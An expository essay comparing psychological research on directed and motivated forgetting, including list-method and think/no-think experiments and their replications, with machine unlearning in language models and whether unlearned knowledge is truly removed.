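# What human directed and motivated forgetting suggests about machine unlearning

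## Forgetting on purpose in people and in language models

Directed forgetting is people's poorer memory for material they have been told to forget. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1960s, along with motivated forgetting, which serves a person's wish not to remember, with or without an instruction. Machine unlearning, a younger branch of computer science, aims to change a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. In both fields, research starts from a person failing to recall a word or a model no longer giving an answer, but that failure alone does not show whether the information is gone.

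Suppose a woman hears a list of forty-eight words that includes *cinnamon*. Later she tries to write the list down and can't recall *cinnamon*. But when a tester shows her *nutmeg*, *cinnamon*, *ginger* and *thyme*, she points to *cinnamon* at once. Now suppose a language model answers "Trieste" when a user asks where a certain minor novelist was born. The developer runs an unlearning procedure, and the model then names some other city or replies that it does not know. Someone then trains the model for a few steps on sentences about the novelist that include the birthplace. The model answers "Trieste" again after far less training than a model that had never learned the fact would need.

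Both cases looked like erasure before the follow-up test, but that description is much harder to defend afterwards. Some doubt remains, because the woman had a one in four chance of guessing right and the model could in principle have learned the birthplace afresh. It therefore matters to compare them with people who never heard the list and with a model whose training never included the fact. The two follow-up tests also differ somewhat, since the woman did not study anything again. The closer human counterpart to the model's case is savings, the reduction in effort when a person relearns something.

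### Availability and accessibility

Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, distinguished available information, which is still in memory, from accessible information, which a person can retrieve under current conditions. For example, we may be unable to recall an acquaintance's name now, but recall it later or recognise it among other names (Koriat, 2000). According to *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process* (Bjork, Bjork and Caughey, 2007), earlier researchers tended to assume that what people recalled from a list reflected what they had stored.

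The design of the 1966 experiment shows how to distinguish what is available in memory from what is accessible. High-school students in the Toronto area heard words grouped by category; *cinnamon* and *pepper*, for instance, followed the phrase "substances for flavoring food". Half of each class then wrote down the words they could recall on blank numbered lines, while the other half did so on sheets that listed the category names. Everyone in a class had received the same treatment until then, so any reliable difference in scores would have to come from retrieval, not from what was in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that one cannot infer what is available from what is accessible. Their account still allowed for some words to decay or for incoming words to erase them.

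They were also wary of recognition tests like the one in the cinnamon story. In these tests, people see the whole word and only have to decide whether it was on the list, so a correct answer does not show that they remembered enough to produce the word themselves. Writing *cinnamon* in response to "substances for flavoring food" is better evidence, as long as the tester allows for lucky guesses.

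Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's *A new theory of disuse and an old theory of stimulus fluctuation* (1992) draws a distinction closely related to the one between availability and accessibility, but treats it as a matter of degree. *Forgetting as a Friend of Learning* (Bjork, 2016) restates the theory. Retrieval strength is how easily an item comes to mind given the cues present now, and storage strength is how firmly the item is tied to everything else in memory. Retrieval strength alone determines the chance of recall, but high storage strength slows the loss of retrieval strength and increases the gain when the person studies the item again. An old friend's name, a former street address or high-school French can thus have high storage strength and still not come to mind. Researchers can observe performance, which reflects retrieval strength, but must infer storage strength.

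This theory tentatively suggests that a model would relearn the novelist's birthplace quickly if unlearning had lowered something like retrieval strength but left something like storage strength high. If unlearning had lowered both, the model should need about as much training as one that had never learned the fact.

The theory does not specify what mechanism changes the two strengths, and Bjork says explicitly that it is not a process model. The theory attributes the loss of retrieval strength to learning and practicing other items rather than to the passage of time. Matuschak, in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition*, quotes this claim and notes that the 1992 chapter offers no empirical support for it.

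### Ways of testing memory

If a memory can fail one test and pass another, a report of forgetting means little until one knows which test the researcher used. Richardson-Klavehn and Bjork (1988), in *Measures of Memory*, sort tests by their instructions. Direct tests refer to an earlier event and ask for knowledge of it:

- **Free recall** gives no help. The tester says, "Write down all the words you heard."
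- **Cued recall** adds a prompt, such as a category name, or one half of a pair that the person studied: FOOT, to which the answer is SHOE.
- **Recognition** asks the person to tell words from the list apart from new ones.

An **indirect test** does not mention the earlier event. For example, the tester shows the letters *cin* and asks for a word that begins with them. Someone who has recently heard *cinnamon* in a list is more likely to say it, sometimes without being able to recall or recognise it as part of the list. Relearning is also an indirect test if the tester asks the person to learn a list without saying whether it is an old one.

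These tests have no fixed order of difficulty, so failure on the one that is usually easiest does not prove that information is lost. Tulving explains in *When is recall higher than recognition?* that recognition usually gives higher scores, but recall can give higher ones when its cues provide better access to the stored information. Storage loss, in the strict sense, means that the information is no longer in the memory or the model, so no cue, test or brief retraining can bring it out. This is a claim about every possible test, and researchers only ever run some of them.

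### Forgetting by instruction and by wish

In directed forgetting experiments, the instruction to forget comes after people have studied the material. In the item method, a cue to remember or forget follows each item. In the list method, a single cue after a whole list tells people to forget everything they have just studied. Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, point out that participants cannot know in advance which cue is coming, so any effect the cue has must be on the memory of an item and not on its first perception. A request for machine unlearning also comes after the model has learned the material.

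Motivated forgetting is a broader category than directed forgetting because it doesn't require an instruction. For example, a person may push away the memory of a quarrel each time something brings it up, to protect her mood or to get on with work. Anderson and Hanslmayr define motivated forgetting as increased forgetting that arises from active processes which give unwanted experiences lower priority. However, psychologists disagree about how much of the forgetting comes from active processes and how much from passive ones. A plainer definition, forgetting that serves a wish not to remember, leaves the cause open.

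### What a developer changes in a model, and why

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the network underlying a language model as layers of connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. According to the *Glossary* from NTIA, a US government agency, the weights help determine what the model outputs for a given input. Nobody can look up an entry for Trieste among them. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a more specific dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In the story about the novelist, the unlearning and the relearning were both weight adjustments of this sort.

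Bjork writes in *Essays on the Concept of Inhibition*, by Anderson, Buzsáki and colleagues, that man-made memory devices replace or erase old information when new information comes in, unless someone takes special precautions. By contrast, a person who learns a new phone number keeps the old one, often recognises it, and can relearn it fast. A language model is man-made, but it does not fit Bjork's description well. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe its knowledge as spread and entangled across billions of weights, with no identifiable unit for each fact. A developer therefore cannot delete a single fact as they would a file.

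One reason to make a language model forget is privacy. A model may reproduce names, addresses or medical records from its training data, and laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) give people a right to erasure. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the 15 million euro fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned. Another reason is copyright, and the same paper cites the suits that several newspapers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. Developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

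These purposes have different requirements. A publisher worried about verbatim copying may be satisfied if the model reliably stops printing the text, and Shankar and colleagues accept suppression of output as a defence in that case under standard conditions. For dangerous knowledge, they think only true forgetting is enough, because a determined attacker may have full access to the weights and will do more than ask the model questions.

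### The standard: a model that never had the data

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the data on which performance should stay intact. Most unlearning methods train the model further, penalising it on the forget set while trying to preserve its performance on the retain set. The usual standard of success is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

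Yoon, Jun and No (2026) set this out formally in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*. Call the full training data *D*, the forget set *F*, and the retain set *R*, which is *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, so repeated runs on *R* would produce a spread of slightly different models. Exact unlearning requires that the procedure, starting from a model trained on *D*, produce models with the same probability distribution as training on *R* would. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to some tolerance. A popular version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much any one piece of data can affect a result. For every set *S* of possible outcomes it requires

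Pr(unlearned model in *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(retrained model in *S*) + δ,

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero the distributions coincide, and larger values give a weaker guarantee.

A model trained without the data will not always be silent or wrong. If the novelist has an Italian surname, a retrained model might well guess an Italian city and sometimes name Trieste. A model that refuses every question about her is therefore further from the standard than one that guesses. The standard can also be stricter than a test on the original questions. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned from mathematical reasoning its developer had no right to use. Blocking the original questions would not be enough if the model could still use that reasoning to solve other hard problems, unless a retrained model could solve them too.

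Retraining would meet the standard by definition, but it takes too much computation to be a routine answer to requests. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a later request could mean starting over. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls retraining computationally intractable for large language models. It is feasible in small experiments. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about fictitious authors, so producing a reference model that was never trained on the forget set takes little computation. Psychologists cannot rerun a person's life without the list, so they use other items or other people for comparison.

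Another difficulty, besides cost, is that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song does not know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates in a trillion-token corpus taught it the words. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, treat finding them as a separate problem. For dangerous knowledge, there may be no definite forget set, only a policy about what the model should not help with. Yoon and colleagues would not call such cases "unlearning". Most researchers use the word more loosely, so a paper that reports successful unlearning may not have compared its model with a retrained one. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects to using that comparison as the standard, on the grounds that the outcome of unlearning depends on the path that the earlier training took.

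### Blocked retrieval or lost storage

Some developers do not attempt removal. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress its expression, and presents suppression as more pragmatic because complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. A method may not achieve what it aims for. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) argue that when privacy is at stake, evaluators should check whether information stays forgotten across the different ways someone might try to recover it. Tulving and Pearlstone made much the same point about retrieval cues in human memory sixty years earlier.

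*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) cites directed forgetting and think/no-think, a procedure in which people repeatedly keep a memory out of mind, as intuitive support for its approach. This support is awkward because, by the paper's own description, these procedures make people's memories less accessible, and someone who asks a company to erase her medical history presumably wants more than that. If unlearning resembles blocked retrieval more than lost storage, how does that affect whether the material comes back and whether anyone can tell that a model has been through unlearning?

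## Telling people to forget a list

In the list method, people learn a list, hear that they can forget it, and learn another. Only at the end do they find out that the experimenter wants the first list after all. Abel, Kuchler and colleagues (2021), in *List-method directed forgetting*, ran a typical version at Regensburg University:

1. A student sees sixteen unrelated German nouns, four seconds each, and tries to memorise them.
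2. The experimenter stages a software crash, explains that the computer showed the wrong list, and asks the student to forget it. Students in a comparison group hear that they should keep the list in mind, and count backwards for a minute to fill the same time.
3. The student studies sixteen new nouns.
4. The student counts backwards for half a minute. The experimenter then admits that the crash was a trick and asks for all the words from the first list, and after that for those from the second.

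Other researchers say that the first list was only practice, or flash a symbol that means "forget" without giving a reason.

The forget group recalled 31.5% of the first list and the remember group 44.5%, or about five words versus seven. Abel and Bäuml (2017), in *Testing the context-change account of list-method directed forgetting*, made the task easier by showing each list twice and giving the first letter of each word at the test. Recall rose to 49.0% in the forget group and 66.2% in the remember group, but the gap remained. MacLeod (1999) found that the gap also appears when the experimenter pays for every word recalled, which suggests that people in the forget group aren't just withholding words they had agreed to forget.

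The second standard finding is that the forget group recalls the next list better. In an experiment in *List-method directed forgetting after prolonged retention interval* (Abel and Bäuml, 2019), students in the forget group recalled 59.6% of the second-list words they had tried to learn, compared with 42.5% in the remember group. This benefit is less dependable than the loss, and had mostly disappeared when the test came twenty minutes later. Abel and Bäuml also cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Pastötter, Kliegl and Bäuml, which found the benefit mainly in experiments where people recalled the second list first.

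The third finding is that an instruction to forget can remove all the interference that earlier learning ordinarily causes in the recall of later learning. *List Method Directed Forgetting* (Sheard and MacLeod, 2005) recounts a 1970 experiment in which Bjork varied the number of word pairs that came before the cue. Without an instruction to forget, people recalled the later pairs less well when there were more early ones. With the instruction, the number of early pairs made no difference. *Disrupted Retrieval in Directed Forgetting* (Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman, 1983) likewise notes that people given a forget cue sometimes do as well as if they had studied the second list alone.

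On that measure, the first list appeared to have been erased. Psychologists considered this explanation in the 1960s but dropped it almost immediately, because people trying to recall other words kept producing the ones they had supposedly deleted.

### Words that nobody was trying to learn

The oldest surviving explanation is selective rehearsal. The remember group keeps rehearsing the first list while studying the second, and the forget group stops. On this account, the forget group recalls less of the first list because they practiced it less, and the instruction to forget doesn't change the memories they already have. Researchers still argue about a test of this idea that Geiselman and colleagues devised.

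Sixty-four students listened to 48 four-letter nouns, seven seconds apart. Before each noun they heard an instruction either to learn it or to judge it by rating how pleasant it was, and the two instructions alternated ("learn hand", then "judge boat"). The experimenters said that they were running two unrelated studies in one session to save time, and that nobody needed to learn the judged words. Halfway through the list, they told half of the students that everything so far had been practice and that they should forget the words they had been learning. They told the others to keep remembering those words. Neither instruction mentioned the judged words.

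After three minutes of reasoning problems, half of each group tried to write down every word they had heard, including the judged ones. The rest marked the words they recognised on a sheet of 96 nouns, half of them new.

On the recall test, the forget group remembered fewer learned words from the first half and more from the second half. The judged words showed the same pattern at a lower level. On the recognition test, the groups did not differ significantly on either kind of word.

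Selective rehearsal does not easily explain either result. The students had no reason to rehearse a word like *boat*, which they had only been asked to judge, so an instruction that only stopped rehearsal should not have affected their memory of it. None of the students who took the recall test said afterwards that they had expected a test on the judged words. And if the remember group had rehearsed the first half for longer, it should have recognised those words better too. Geiselman and colleagues concluded that the instruction had blocked access to memories from a whole stretch of time, including things the students had not been asked to forget. They allowed that rehearsal may have played some part, since the instruction impaired recall of the learned words more than the judged ones in this experiment.

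Students in the forget group assigned 63% of the learned words from the first half to the correct half, compared with 92% in the remember group. They also wrote down the words they recalled in an order that had little to do with the order in which they had heard them. Geiselman and colleagues likened this to posthypnotic amnesia, in which a hypnotised person follows a suggestion to forget. A hypnotist can lift that suggestion with a prearranged signal, and much of the memory returns, but in 1983 there was no convincing way to reverse an ordinary instruction to forget.

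Three more experiments dealt with simpler explanations. Students might have accidentally rehearsed some of the judged words along with the words to learn, so in the second experiment one set named only living things and the other only objects. The instruction to forget still reduced recall of the judged words. In the third experiment, students could write the words in any order, and the forget group tended to begin with the second half, which might have interfered with their recall of the first. In the fourth, the experimenters told 92 students which half to recall first, and the forgetting appeared in both orders.

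Kimball and Metcalfe repeated the study in 2001 with five changes meant to keep people from forming or using associations between learned and judged words. According to Sheard and MacLeod, forgetting then appeared only for the learned words, as selective rehearsal predicts. If people had recalled *boat* partly through its association with *hand*, forgetting *hand* would have made *boat* harder to recall too.

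Abel and Bäuml replicated the original result with 128 students in 2019. Averaged over both kinds of word, first-list recall was 32.2% in the remember group and 21.4% in the forget group, and it fell about as much for the judged words as for the learned ones. Sixteen students said they had not fully believed the judged words would go untested, but excluding these students did not change the results. However, the experiment closely followed the 1983 procedure without Kimball and Metcalfe's changes, so it does not rule out their explanation.

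### Inhibition or a change of setting

The two main alternatives to selective rehearsal both explain the forgetting as a failure of retrieval. The retrieval-inhibition account, which Geiselman and colleagues favoured, holds that a control process makes the first list harder to reach. The context-change account, which Sahakyan and Kelley proposed in 2002, holds that people follow the instruction by thinking about something else, which changes their mental context. They study the second list in this new context and are still in it at the test, so it doesn't help them recall the first list. On either account, the forget group could have stored the first list as firmly as the remember group did, whereas if selective rehearsal is right, the forget group has less to recover.

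Sahakyan and Kelley tested their idea by changing people's frame of mind without asking them to forget anything. Between the lists, they asked people to imagine what they would do if they were invisible. These people later recalled the first list poorly, much like people who had been told to forget it. Both groups forgot less when the experimenters helped them return to their original frame of mind before the test.

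If the two kinds of forgetting have the same cause, they should fade at the same rate. A person's mental setting drifts over time. Soon after study, an extra shift between the lists makes a noticeable difference, but by the next day the settings of both lists are so remote that the shift should hardly matter. Abel and Bäuml tested this in 2017 with an imagination task in which students imagined walking through their childhood home and sketched it. The table gives the percentage of first-list words recalled. The first two rows come from an experiment with 144 students, and the last two from one with 216.

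| Time before the test | Remember group | Forget group | Imagination group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 66.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| 20 minutes | 47.4 | 32.3 | 49.5 |
| 3 minutes | 60.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 |
| 24 hours | 43.1 | 31.9 | 42.4 |

At the short delays, imagination and instruction impaired memory equally, but at the long delays only the instruction still did. Abel and Bäuml found the same pattern in 2019 with 256 students, a plain recall test and two different imagination tasks. This is strong evidence that a change of setting cannot be the whole explanation. The table also shows that the imagination group lost almost no words over time but recovered none, while the remember group fell to its level. Abel and Bäuml could only guess why.

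Brain recordings also distinguish the forget instruction from imagination. In studies from 2008, only the forget instruction led to a sustained drop in synchrony between distant brain areas, at around 11 to 13 cycles per second. Other measurements fit context change better. *A neural signature of contextually mediated intentional forgetting* reports that scene-related brain activity, which served as a sign of the first list's context, fell more after an instruction to forget than after one to remember. But this activity could fall because people were thinking new thoughts or because they were suppressing the old ones, so the result can't distinguish context change from inhibition.

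An instruction to forget seems to do nothing by itself. Pastötter and Bäuml showed in 2007 that people forgot the first list only if they went on to study a second one, and that imagination also caused forgetting only when a second list followed. In Abel and colleagues' experiment, half of the 400 students counted backwards instead of studying a second list. Among them, those asked to forget recalled 57.3% of the first list and those asked to remember recalled 54.6%, a difference well within chance. There was still no forgetting after twenty minutes.

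Inhibition explains this naturally, because there is no new learning to protect from the old list until people start studying the second one. Supporters of context change can reply that the instruction shifts the mental context only slightly, and that studying new words makes the shift last. Selective rehearsal in its original form also fits the result, because it concerns what people do while they study the second list. A newer version, in which the remember group gains its advantage by rehearsing during a long wait before the test, fits poorly because twenty minutes should have been long enough for a difference between the groups to appear.

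### The case for rehearsal

Sheard and MacLeod thought that psychologists had rejected rehearsal as an explanation for this forgetting too soon. They first compared each person's recall of the two lists, as many researchers did at the time. People recalled less of the first list, which they had been told to forget, but only because they recalled the first and last few words of the second list so well. A process that suppressed the entire first list should have lowered recall throughout that list.

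Sheard and MacLeod then made a fairer comparison, between the first list of a forget group and the first list of a remember group, and found no reliable difference. The forget group's advantage was at the start of the second list. They inferred that nobody had forgotten anything, and that people who no longer had to remember the first list had put more effort into the opening words of the second.

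This explains the benefit better than the loss. Later studies also found the benefit mainly in the early words of the second list, and many researchers now think the instruction at least lets people start learning afresh. But the Regensburg experiments also made the fairer comparison, and they repeatedly found a loss on the first list. Pastötter and Bäuml pooled data from 280 people in 2010 and found that the loss affected words at every position.

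Some evidence fits more than one explanation. In 2000 Conway and colleagues gave people an extra memory task during the second list, and the forgetting shrank or disappeared. Supporters of inhibition say inhibition takes mental effort, which the extra task used up. Sheard and MacLeod say the extra task kept the remember group from rehearsing the first list, which removed that group's advantage.

What people do between study and test should help show whether selective rehearsal explains the forgetting, but the experiments conflict. Sheard and MacLeod found the pattern that selective rehearsal predicts. They gave some people a demanding spatial task during the wait, and left others free to rehearse and promised to pay them for each word they recalled. Only people who were free to rehearse and expected a test on the second list alone recalled that list significantly better than the first. Warning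 people that the test would cover both lists removed the difference.

Abel and Bäuml found the reverse in 2019. Students spent twenty minutes either on a series of demanding mental tests or on watching coloured shapes and pressing a key when one appeared twice in a row, which they found very easy and rather boring. After the demanding tests, the remember group recalled 46.1% of the first list and the forget group 23.6%. After the easy task, the figures were 36.9% and 34.8%, and the forgetting had disappeared. If rehearsal explained the gap between the groups, the easy task should have widened it, because it leaves more room for rehearsal.

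The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Sheard and MacLeod compared two lists in the same people, and their figures combine any harm to recall of the first list with any benefit to the second. Still, Abel and Bäuml describe the 2019 result as a challenge to all three explanations. Neither inhibition nor context change gives an obvious reason why recall of a list should recover after twenty uneventful minutes.

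Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *The Mechanisms Underlying Interference and Inhibition*, a review, presents inhibition as the assumed mechanism, while *Directed Forgetting and the Production Effect* counts context change among the dominant explanations. Rehearsal alone does not explain the loss of judged words, unless Kimball and Metcalfe are right about associations. Nor does context change alone explain forgetting that lasts a day. The inhibition account has survived these tests best, but partly because it predicts so little. As Abel and Bäuml point out, it did not predict whether the forgetting should last, and its supporters had to add that assumption after the results came in.

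### The dispute over recognition

The claim that the first list is still in memory rests largely on recognition tests, so it matters whether the instruction to forget harms recognition. Abel and colleagues tested this on 312 students, using lists of thirty words. They scored each student by the share of old words correctly accepted minus the share of new words wrongly accepted. Thirty seconds after study, the remember group scored 0.63 on the first list and the forget group scored 0.65. After a day, the scores were 0.33 and 0.34. Recognition was much worse after a day, but the instruction to forget did no harm that an experiment of this size could detect.

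In 2006, Benjamin disputed the broader claim that the list method does not affect recognition, reporting that people recognise the second list better after being told to forget the first. Other researchers have found this benefit only some of the time, and Abel and colleagues found a small one. The benefit means that "no effect on recognition" is too strong a description of the method, but it is compatible with the claim that recognition of the first list is unaffected.

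In 2009 Sahakyan and colleagues found forgetting of the first list on recognition tests that made people rely more on the context in which they had seen a word. Dames, Brand and Ragni (2022), in *Evidence for Multiple Mechanisms Underlying List-Method Directed Forgetting*, ran an online experiment in which people studied three lists. Before the third list, half the participants were told they could forget the first two. For each word on the test, participants said which list it came from or that it was new.

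Overall, the forget group recognised words from the second of the three lists about as well as the remember group, but it did worse on words near the end of that list, which people would have had the least time to rehearse before the instruction came. It was also as good as the remember group at saying that a word came from that list, whereas the students in 1983 had often put forgotten words in the wrong half. Dames and colleagues conclude that no single explanation covers their results. The comparison with 1983 is loose because, as Abel and Bäuml had already warned, experiments with three lists tend to give different results from experiments with two.

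Sheard and MacLeod suggest that recognition tests usually show no forgetting because the loss in recall is fairly small to begin with and such effects tend to shrink on recognition tests, perhaps to nothing. Supporters of inhibition say that seeing a word again releases it from inhibition. If so, a recognition test partly undoes the forgetting it is meant to measure.

### How well the effect holds up

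The loss in recall is well established, moderate in size and fairly easy to eliminate. In the Regensburg experiments that included a second list and a demanding task before any long wait, the forget group recalled about 11 to 23 percentage points less of the first list than the remember group. Other researchers have found the effect with pictures, memories from people's own lives and habits. The evidence that it lasts a day is also stronger than it was before 2017. Earlier studies gave mixed results and often lacked a remember group or an early test for comparison.

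Some studies have failed to find this effect. Sheard and MacLeod found none, and Golding and Gottlob found forgetting only when people recalled the second list before the first. That order isn't always necessary, since the Regensburg students forgot even though they always recalled the first list first. In a 2006 advertising study, people forgot a list of computer features after three minutes but not after eighteen. They were also asked to imagine a radical change in technology, which may have produced the short-lived kind of forgetting that imagination causes.

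Rest can also remove the effect. In 2017 Schlichting and Bäuml found no forgetting when people relaxed with music or pictures for just over a minute before the test. Abel and Bäuml reported in 2013 that the effect survived twelve hours awake but not twelve hours that included a night's sleep. The students they tested after 24 hours in 2017 had presumably slept too but still showed the effect, so the role of sleep is unclear.

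Much of the best recent evidence comes from one laboratory, whose participants were nearly all students, in groups of 24 to 52. The 1983 study had as few as 16 in a group. The 2012 meta-analysis is useful on the second list, but several laboratories still need to run the same planned experiment on the first. The basic effect would probably replicate. Such an experiment matters more for the finer results that distinguish between the explanations, such as the finding that forgetting disappears after a boring task.

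It is also uncertain how precisely people can choose what to forget. *Does Amount of Pre-cue Encoding Modulate Selective List Method Directed Forgetting?* (Kliegl, Pastötter and Bäuml, 2020) describes earlier evidence that people who had learned two short lists could forget the irrelevant one without forgetting the relevant one. In the 1983 study, though, the forgetting also affected words that the instruction had not mentioned.

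### One cue for each word

The item method, which gives every word its own cue, produces forgetting in a different way. At the end, the experimenter asks for all the words, whatever their cues. Hall, Fawcett and colleagues (2021) meta-analysed many such experiments and found that memory for neutral items was 19.6 percentage points better after a remember cue than after a forget cue (95% confidence interval 16.1 to 23.1). For emotional items, the difference was 15.1 points.

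Most psychologists explain this effect by selective rehearsal. People can hold a word in mind until its cue arrives, rehearse it if the cue says to remember, and otherwise use the time to rehearse earlier words they need to keep. They therefore never properly learn the words they are told to forget. This would explain why the difference between the two kinds of words appears in recognition as well as recall, although Hall and colleagues found that it was larger in recall. It would also explain why money does not help much. When Woodward and Bjork paid people to recall both kinds of words in 1971, they still recalled few of the ones they had been told to forget.

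For this reason Johnson argued in 1994 that only the list method produces true forgetting, because an item-method cue is in effect an instruction not to learn. By that reasoning the list method is also the closer parallel to machine unlearning. Sheard and MacLeod reject such a sharp division because they think rehearsal explains forgetting under both methods. Some recent work also makes the division less clear. *Directed Forgetting and the Production Effect* cites studies in which a change of context, as well as rehearsal, seems to contribute to item-method forgetting.

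## Keeping a memory out of mind, and whether this causes forgetting

In list experiments, people are told once to forget a list, soon after studying it. But someone who wants to keep a quarrel out of mind has to push the memory away each time she passes the restaurant where it happened. The think/no-think procedure imitates this repeated effort with pairs of words. People learn the pairs, then repeatedly see the first word of some pairs while trying to keep the second out of mind. Later, the experimenter asks them to recall the second word.

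Researchers compare recall of the no-think words with recall of words from baseline pairs, which people learn along with the others but do not see during the think/no-think phase. If people recall the no-think words less well, this is called suppression-induced forgetting. It would be surprising, because people have had many more reminders of the no-think words, and reminders normally help memory.

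### The original experiments

Anderson and Green (2001), in *Suppressing unwanted memories by executive control*, introduced the procedure at the University of Oregon. They adapted it from the go/no-go task, in which a person or a monkey responds to most signals but has to hold still for others. Their first experiment went as follows:

1. Students studied 40 pairs of weakly related words, such as *ordeal* and *roach*, and ten filler pairs. They practised until they could recall at least half of the second words when they saw the first.
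2. The experimenters showed the students fifteen first words whose partners they would have to keep out of mind, so that they would know these words on sight.
3. In the think/no-think phase, first words appeared one at a time over 377 trials. For most of them, students said the partner aloud as fast as they could. For the fifteen no-think words, they had to look at the word for four seconds without letting its partner enter consciousness. If they said the partner anyway, they heard a loud beep.
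4. The experimenters then asked for every partner, whatever the earlier instruction. On the original-cue test, students saw *ordeal*. On the new-cue test, they saw "insect r___". Everyone took both tests, and half took the new-cue test first.

Two-thirds of the trials called for an answer, so answering became a habit that students had to stop on the other trials. Each pair came up 0, 1, 8 or 16 times, with five pairs for each number under each instruction. The pairs that never came up were the baseline. Suppressing one word 16 times took only about a minute.

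Students recalled a word better at the end the more often they had said it, and worse the more often they had suppressed it. After sixteen suppressions, recall was significantly below baseline. The loss was about as large with new cues as with the original ones, which Anderson and Green took as a sign that suppression had affected the memory of *roach* itself and not just its link to *ordeal*.

The students might have remembered the words but kept quiet, because during the long training they had heard a beep whenever they said one. To test this, Anderson and Green ran a second experiment in which they encouraged guessing and paid 25 cents for each correct answer, up to four dollars. Guessing raised recall of both no-think and baseline words on the original-cue test, but the gap between them remained.

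Students might also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find and played along. In the third experiment, Anderson and Green told them the opposite of the real hypothesis: trying not to think about something makes people think about it more, so memory for the no-think words should improve. Students mostly believed this (4.2 out of 5 on average), but they still forgot the no-think words.

This false explanation came from real experiments, in which people who have spent several minutes trying not to think of a white bear often report more thoughts of it afterwards than people who never tried. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reviews both white-bear and think/no-think experiments and considers this rebound poorly established. In one meta-analysis, 46% of the results were in the opposite direction, and the average rebound was no longer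 significant after a correction for small-study bias. White-bear experiments also count how often a thought comes up when people are free to think about anything, whereas think/no-think experiments test whether people can recall a word when they try.

In the fourth experiment, sixteen students had to recall the partner silently and hold back only the spoken word. Their later recall did not fall, however often they had kept quiet, and the difference from the first three experiments was statistically reliable. Anderson and Green concluded that the forgetting comes from keeping a memory out of awareness, not from stopping speech. However, silent recall is also practice, which could have hidden a small harm to memory from holding back speech.

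Anderson and Green could not check what went through students' minds during the four seconds. Later researchers asked people whether the unwanted word had come to mind, and Niczyporuk reports that it did so less often as people kept suppressing it. This suggests that people get better at the task, although the evidence relies on their own reports.

Each experiment except the fourth had 32 students. Each condition had only five pairs, so one word changed a student's score by 20 percentage points. The results were consistent across three experiments and two tests, but other laboratories needed to repeat them.

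### Early attempts to repeat the result

For *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments with the same design. People saw the reminders 1, 8 or 16 times and took both tests. None of the experiments produced reliable forgetting on either test, and the researchers concluded that the effect was apparently not robust.

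Other failures had gone unpublished. Ineke Wessel, a Dutch psychologist, began trying to repeat the Oregon experiments in 2001, using a translation of the original instructions. Two experiments found no significant forgetting, and another in 2007 found forgetting with the original cues but not with new ones. *A multiverse analysis of early attempts to replicate memory suppression* (Wessel, Albers and colleagues, 2020) reported these results and reanalysed two experiments that Wessel had published in 2005 and 2010.

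A multiverse analysis runs every reasonable version of a statistical test instead of choosing one. Researchers have to decide, for example, whether to remove people with extreme scores and whether to allow for the order of the two tests. If they try several options and report only the one that gives a significant result, they can report effects that don't exist. Wessel and colleagues planned 27 analyses for each test in each sample. The table gives the average percentage of words recalled, before adjusting for extreme scores, and the number of original-cue analyses that showed significant forgetting. The no-think figures are for the words that people had suppressed most often.

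| Sample | People | Original cue: baseline | Original cue: no-think | New cue: baseline | New cue: no-think | Significant analyses, original cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02, unpublished | 49 | 86.1 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 1 |
| 2007, unpublished | 36 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 25 |
| 2002–03, published 2005 | 68 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 10 |
| 2004–05, published 2010 | 80 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 78.0 | 78.8 | 26 |

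The four samples differ much more in statistical significance than in what people recalled. With the original cues, people in all four samples recalled fewer no-think words than baseline words, by 4 to 9 percentage points. The average loss, weighted by the number of people, is about 6 points. With new cues, the average loss is only about 1 point, and only one analysis across the four samples was significant.

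The 2005 paper presented its result as evidence of forgetting. Wessel and colleagues wrote that this conclusion should be tempered, since only 10 of the 27 analyses support it. They also suspected that many experiments, including the original ones, were too small to detect the effect reliably.

### Pooled results and a registered replication

Stramaccia, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Memory suppression and its deficiency in psychological disorders*, pooled 96 effects from 25 studies that compared healthy people with people who had a psychological disorder or scored high on a related trait. They measured forgetting as a standardised effect size, which is roughly the average difference in recall divided by how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Healthy people showed an effect of 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.43), though Stramaccia and colleagues warned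 that publication bias might have inflated this estimate.

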